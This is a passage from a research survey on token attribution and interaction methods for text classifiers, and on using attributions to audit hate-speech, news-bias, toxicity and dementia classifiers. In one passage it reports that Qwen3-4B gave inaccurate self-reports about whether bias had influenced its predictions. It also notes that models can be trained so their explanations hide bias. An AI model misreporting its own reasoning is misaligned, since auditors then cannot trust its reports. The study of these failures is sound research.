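The sum runs over all sets S that contain neither token. For "not bad" the only such set is the empty one, and the index is 4. Adding it to the ordinary Shapley values gives 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, but the review scored 1. Faith-Shap (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) instead fits a formula with interaction terms to the partial texts. Here it gives −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +4 for the pair, which add up to 1.

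Pair scores cannot distinguish an effect that needs three words together from separate effects of each pair. If a classifier adds one point only for the complete phrase "waste of time", each of the three pairs gets an index of 1/2. A classifier that adds half a point for every visible pair of these words would get exactly the same pair scores. Telling the two classifiers apart requires scores for triples, and a 200-token review has about 1.3 million triples, compared with 19,900 pairs.

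Hierarchical explanations reduce this number by considering only neighbouring words. Chen, Zheng and Ji proposed such a method for text classifiers in 2020. It starts with the whole text, repeatedly splits it where the interaction between the two sides is weakest, and scores each resulting phrase. The splits depend on the classifier rather than on a tree fixed in advance, so "not bad" is likely to stay together until late. The nested phrases are easy to read, but if "not" comes several words before "good", the smallest phrase that contains both also contains everything in between.

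*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions between any tokens, however far apart. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and chooses its masks with methods from channel coding, the theory of sending messages over noisy lines. Each important interaction then leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's outputs, which an algorithm can decode without testing every group of tokens. The paper reports that SPEX can handle more than 1,000 features; 1,000 features form about 166 million triples. On a sentiment dataset and two question-answering datasets, SPEX was better than other methods at predicting model outputs and recovering interactions.

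SPEX can fail if its assumption of few interactions is wrong, and it may still need too many model calls for slow or expensive models. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), fits decision trees to the model's outputs for masked texts and then extracts the interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many calls as SPEX. Both methods rely on masked texts, so an interaction they find may partly reflect the effect of the masks on the model.

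Readability is a harder problem. SPEX writes the value function in terms of x = +1 for a visible token and −1 for a hidden one. In this form, the "not bad" game becomes

v = −0.5 + 0.5x_not + x_not x_bad.

"Bad" has no term of its own here, although it had a coefficient of −2 in the earlier formula. Both formulas reproduce all four scores exactly, but the earlier one measures the effect of "bad" when "not" is hidden, while this one averages its effects with "not" hidden and visible. A user who doesn't know which form the software uses could easily misread either. Kang and colleagues leave open how much people can learn from the interactions. Yu, who helped develop SPEX, raises similar doubts in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026).

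Scoring whole sentences is a much simpler alternative. In a study by Zafar and colleagues, people labelled texts more accurately with the highest-scoring sentences highlighted than with the highest-scoring tokens, and took no longer. Sentence scores also varied less between SHAP runs. But the labelling test measured how well people could find the correct label, not whether they understood the classifier.

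To test whether two particular words interact, a developer needs only four model calls: the full text, the text without each word in turn, and the text without both. In a review where either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for a score of 1, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the negative sign means that the two words duplicate each other's effect.

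## Auditing hate speech, news and medical classifiers with attributions

An auditor of a hate-speech classifier might ask whether a comment about Muslims would get a different label if it were about Christians. The direct test is to swap the words and run the classifier again. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) examines whether attributions reveal the same bias, comparing 16 variants of attribution methods, including KernelSHAP and DecompX. The best ones could detect biased predictions. Attributions also helped as a training signal, but they were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several classifiers.

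### Swapping the group in a comment

Wang and colleagues used comments from two public collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, that mention a race, gender or religion. They left out comments with slurs, since a slur can be a good reason to call a comment toxic. In each remaining comment, they replaced the words for one group with words for another and measured how far the probability of the predicted class ŷ moved:

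unfairness = | p(ŷ | original) − average of p(ŷ | versions about other groups) |.

For a BERT classifier on Civil Comments, swapping race words changed the predicted probability by 3.17 percentage points on average, and swapping gender words changed it by 0.66 points.

They then took the attribution of the group word in the original comment, or the largest in absolute value if there were several. A useful method should give these words larger scores in comments where the swap matters more. To test this, they correlated the scores with unfairness separately for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute correlations. Because of the absolute values, even random scores would produce an average slightly above 0.

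The table shows their results for race on BERT. Occlusion is another name for hiding one token at a time.

| Method | Correlation with unfairness | Comprehensiveness | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.330 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.330 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 4.81 | 0.064 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.026 |
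| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.064 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | 0.074 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 7.44 | 0.025 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.138 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.026 |

Wang and colleagues recommend occlusion and the L2 norms of gradient-based scores because these did well across models and kinds of bias. Attention weights did not do consistently well, and on the language model Qwen3-4B their correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.32 for the L2 norm of the gradient and 0.27 for occlusion.

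Occlusion has an advantage here because hiding a word is similar to swapping it. But the two can still give different results, as three invented classifiers show. The first three columns of numbers give the probability of "toxic" for the same comment.

| Classifier | With "woman" | With "man" | Word hidden | Drop when hidden | Change when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
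| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |

Classifier B treats any mention of gender as a sign of toxicity, but it treats women and men alike. Classifier C is biased, but occlusion misses the bias because the classifier responds the same way whether the word "woman" is visible or hidden.

KernelSHAP's poor result is weak evidence against Shapley values. Occlusion needs about one model call per token, and KernelSHAP took less than half as long, so it must have used very few masked copies. Captum, the library Wang and colleagues used for it, draws 25 by default, which would fit the short runtime. Yang and colleagues found 25 copies far too few for stable rankings, so KernelSHAP might do much better with more.

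### Right size, wrong sign

For gradient-based methods, Wang and colleagues reduced each token's 768 numbers to one score by taking either the mean or the L2 norm. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the mean is the usual signed score divided by 768, and this division doesn't affect a correlation. In the table, the mean did worse than the norm for every method that has results for both.

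Wang and colleagues think this is because a signed score has to capture the direction of a word's effect as well as its size, while a norm only has to capture the size. Suppose swapping the group moves the prediction by 1, 1, 5 and 5 points in four comments. A method that measures these sizes perfectly but gets half the signs wrong might give scores of +1, −1, +5 and −5. These scores have a correlation of 0 with unfairness, but without the signs it would be 1.

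Keeping the signs of attributions does little harm if they are correct. Occlusion did almost as well with signs (0.62) as without them (0.66), probably because words for one group usually push towards the same label. But gradient times input often gave planted words the wrong sign, and averaging the plain gradient also loses much of its size.

### Faithfulness scores pointed elsewhere

DecompX ranked first among the 15 methods tested on BERT in both masking tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. This is useful independent support for its earlier results, since the comparison included occlusion and signed integrated gradients. But six methods in the table tracked unfairness better than DecompX.

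Occlusion is the clearest example of the mismatch. Removing the signs from its scores cut comprehensiveness on BERT from 13.16 to 0.79 but slightly improved the correlation with unfairness. The drop on BERT also shows that signed scores can do much better than unsigned ones on a masking test, although comprehensiveness did not fall on Qwen3-4B.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. Masking tests depend on every token's score, while the audit uses only the scores of the group words. Masking also removes a word, while the audit replaces it with a word for another group. A further difference is that masking tests rank tokens within one text, while the audit compares scores between texts. A method could therefore rank the words of every comment correctly and still fail the audit if its scores were higher in some comments than others for unrelated reasons.

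An auditor who picks an attribution method by its faithfulness score can end up with one that is worse at detecting bias. In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, Firmawan and Darnoto found that SHAP did better than attention weights in token-removal tests on film reviews and hate speech. KernelSHAP also had higher comprehensiveness on BERT in the fairness audit, but attention weights were far better at finding predictions that depended on race.

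### A filter for suspicious predictions

To see how useful the scores could be in practice, Wang and colleagues used the L2 norm of the gradient to rank 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B on comments about race. Average unfairness was 5.02 points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. Prompting Qwen3-4B to report whether bias had influenced its predictions worked badly. Its output was yes for only 86 of them, and their average unfairness was 0.065 points, compared with 2.59 for the rest.

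Part of the gradient's success may reflect the model's confidence. If a model is almost certain of its answer, neither a swap nor a tiny change to an embedding moves the probability much, so both measures are small. Ranking the predictions by the model's uncertainty alone would show how much the attributions add.

An auditor with a list of group words can also swap them directly, which takes one extra model call per comment if there are two groups. Attributions are more useful when the list is incomplete. In one test, Wang and colleagues looked only at the scores of five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her") but measured unfairness by swapping words from a list of 222 per gender. The correlations between the scores and the measured unfairness hardly changed.

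### Choosing and training a fairer classifier

For the second question, Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary BERT classifier with six trained using methods meant to reduce bias. They ranked the seven by the average absolute attribution score of the group words in a few hundred validation comments, then compared this ranking with one based on unfairness on the test set. No attribution method consistently predicted the test-set ranking as well as swapping the groups in the validation comments did. For Qwen3-4B with four different prompts, the ranking from swaps matched the test-set ranking exactly.

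Attributions from different classifiers are hard to compare because training against bias can change the attribution scores. A swap measures a change in probability, which means the same thing for every classifier. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a model by its attributions, especially since attributions often take more computation than swaps.

Swaps don't cover every kind of fairness either. Training one of the six BERT classifiers on extra copies of the comments with the groups swapped reduced its unfairness for race from 3.17 points to 0.50, but the gap between the groups' false negative rates grew from 10.04 points to 18.45. Neither attributions nor measurements on the validation set predicted such group gaps better than chance.

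For the third question, they added a penalty for large attributions on group words to the usual training objective:

L = L_task + α L_debias,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. They chose α by a combination of accuracy and fairness on the validation set. The penalty improved fairness on many measures with little loss of accuracy, but not on all of them. With one version based on integrated gradients, the gap in false negative rates between the two racial groups fell from 8.85 points to 2.14, and accuracy fell by about one point. The gap in false positive rates grew from 1.04 to 3.34.

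Combining the penalty with other debiasing techniques brought unfairness close to zero in some cases. Wang and colleagues did not report the accuracy of these combinations, and a classifier that gave every comment the same probability would also have zero unfairness.

Developers can also train a model so that its explanations look harmless while its predictions stay biased. Wang and colleagues checked whether their own penalty had made the remaining bias harder to detect. Occlusion and most L2-based scores still worked, but attention weights became much less informative, particularly when the penalty had been based on attention. An auditor who has reason to distrust the developer is safer swapping words and checking whether the prediction changes, because that test doesn't depend on explanations.

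### Loaded words in the news

*Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) uses SHAP to compare two classifiers, bias-detector and DA-RoBERTa, that label news sentences as biased or neutral. DA-RoBERTa had additional training on text from its field. Ghosh explained each classifier's predictions for 100 sentences it correctly flagged as biased, 100 it correctly labelled neutral, and all its false positives in the sample (37 for bias-detector and 12 for DA-RoBERTa).

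In bias-detector, SHAP values were larger on average for false positives (0.0354 in absolute terms) than for correctly flagged sentences, while in DA-RoBERTa they were smaller. Ghosh concludes that bias-detector relies on strong but misleading cues. Sentence length could produce the same pattern, though. If a sentence's SHAP values are all positive and add 0.4 to the predicted probability, they average 0.04 over ten words and 0.02 over twenty. With only 37 and 12 false positives, a few short sentences could change the averages.

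Ghosh reports false positive rates of 15.6% for bias-detector and 5.7% for DA-RoBERTa, but these are false positives as a share of the sentences chosen for SHAP. The published precision and recall imply that the classifiers wrongly flagged about 8.4% and 2.7% of neutral sentences, respectively. DA-RoBERTa also missed 30% of the biased sentences, compared with 20% for bias-detector, so it may have fewer false positives just because it flags fewer sentences overall.

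The attributions do support the narrower conclusion that loaded words such as "dubious" carry large scores in both classifiers. In bias-detector, "illegal" counted towards "biased" in both correct and incorrect predictions. Replacing "illegal" with a neutral word would show whether it caused a particular false alarm. Ghosh also suggests that DA-RoBERTa is more sensitive than bias-detector to whether a loaded word appears in a quotation or in the surrounding narrative. Testing this would require comparing predictions for the same word in a quotation and in the reporter's own voice.

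### Insults and implied insults

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested it on 4,000. Its accuracy was 94%, but a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would have reached 92.1%, because only 316 were toxic. RoBERTa missed 120 of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

Dhara and Sheth then explained selected predictions with SHAP and integrated gradients. SHAP put most of the score on a few insults or political terms, while integrated gradients spread it over more of the text. They take this as a sign that integrated gradients capture more context. But noise or an unsuitable baseline can also spread scores out, and they ran no faithfulness test that could distinguish these causes. Their published examples also can't be compared directly, because the SHAP charts are for comments flagged as toxic,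 while the integrated gradients list is for one labelled harmless.

When a classifier wrongly flags a comment, a SHAP score concentrated on one word suggests which word to investigate. Replacing only that word would show whether it triggered the label. Missed comments are harder to diagnose because a heatmap cannot highlight an insult that the writer only implied. Dhara and Sheth attribute many of these errors to indirect toxicity. An auditor could test this by making the implied insult explicit and checking whether the classifier then flags the comment.

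### Signs of dementia in a picture description

Mistaking an attribution for evidence about people is a particular risk in medicine. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) studies three BERT classifiers that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing the Cookie Theft picture, in which a child on a stool reaches for cookies while a sink overflows.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained three classifiers five times each and tested them on 48 transcripts. One classifier, called DAPF, adds the sentence "Patient has diagnosis [MASK]" to the transcript and predicts the missing word. The other two predict from the [CLS] token, one with the added sentence and one without. DAPF averaged 82.9% accuracy and the other two 80.8%, a difference of one transcript.

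Integrated gradients ranked "reach", "something" and "cookies" among the words that counted most towards dementia in DAPF. "Okay" counted most strongly against it. "Uh" also counted against it, but less strongly, although hesitation can accompany cognitive impairment. Partition SHAP highlighted similar kinds of words but often gave them the opposite sign. Only 11 of the 20 words with the strongest average scores under integrated gradients had the same sign under SHAP, and about 10 would match by chance. SHAP even scored "reach" as evidence for dementia and "reaching" as evidence against it.

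Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up, because the integrated gradients were averaged over five trained models, while SHAP was run on only one. SHAP was also limited to 500 model calls per transcript, which can leave neighbouring tokens with shared scores.

Masking tests gave further reason for doubt. Restoring the top 20% of words that supposedly pointed to dementia should have raised its predicted probability. The probability instead fell by 3.5 percentage points in DAPF, while it rose by about 8 in the other two classifiers. But as Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde define their tests, masking these words and then restoring them should produce equal and opposite changes, which the published figures do not show. Some detail of the procedure must be missing, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

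The attributions indicate that DAPF's scores often fall on words about the picture and on conversational habits. They don't show that "reach" is a symptom or that saying "uh" is a sign of health. Removing every "uh" from the transcripts would show whether fillers affect the prediction. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde recommend such tests, with changes based on clinically meaningful features of speech. Even a clear effect would describe only the classifier, and establishing a link with dementia would require data from patients.

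### How people read the colours

Readers can also misjudge a heat-map whose scores are correct. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 50 people each saw 150 short review sentences with coloured words. They rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colours were assigned at random, so any pattern in the ratings that the colours didn't explain had to come from the readers or the display.

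Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually during the experiment. Words with a strong positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly rated words by how important they themselves would have found them. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter.

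Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with a fact-checking task, and in English with real integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings both times. A word's position in the sentence mattered only in the German experiment.

The colours of neighbouring words can also affect how people judge a word. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people the same question about sentences from Wikipedia, showing 64 of them random scores and 36 SHAP values. With random scores, a strongly coloured left neighbour in the same phrase could make a word seem more important, as "New" might do for "York". Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect. With SHAP values, the right neighbour in a phrase had the clearest influence, and whether it raised or lowered a word's perceived importance depended on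 how strongly the word itself was coloured. Jacovi and colleagues present the study as proof that such effects exist, and don't claim that the same patterns hold for other languages or readers.

These distortions matter for audits because many words for groups are short. When both have the same colour, "he" may look less important than a longer word beside it. Schuff and colleagues found that showing the scores as bars above the words removed the effect of word length, but not most of the other distortions. Adjusting the colours to offset the expected errors removed the drift over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

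Showing attribution scores without their signs may help people who are looking only for bias. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to judge from heat-maps how much 48 predictions relied on racial bias. The annotators' ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 when they saw absolute occlusion scores, 0.34 when they saw signed occlusion scores, and 0.25 when they saw KernelSHAP scores. The annotators found the L2 norm of gradient times input easiest to interpret, but with it their ratings correlated at only 0.12. With so few predictions, these differences could be due to chance, but a heat-map that is easy to interpret may not help people find bias.

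Many readers want more than highlighted words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that detects fake reviews, most participants judged word highlighting negatively, though a few liked it for quick reading. One asked for a short note beside the highlights "saying why they are relevant". Attribution scores don't contain that information, so someone would have to work it out by changing the text and checking how the classifier's output changes.
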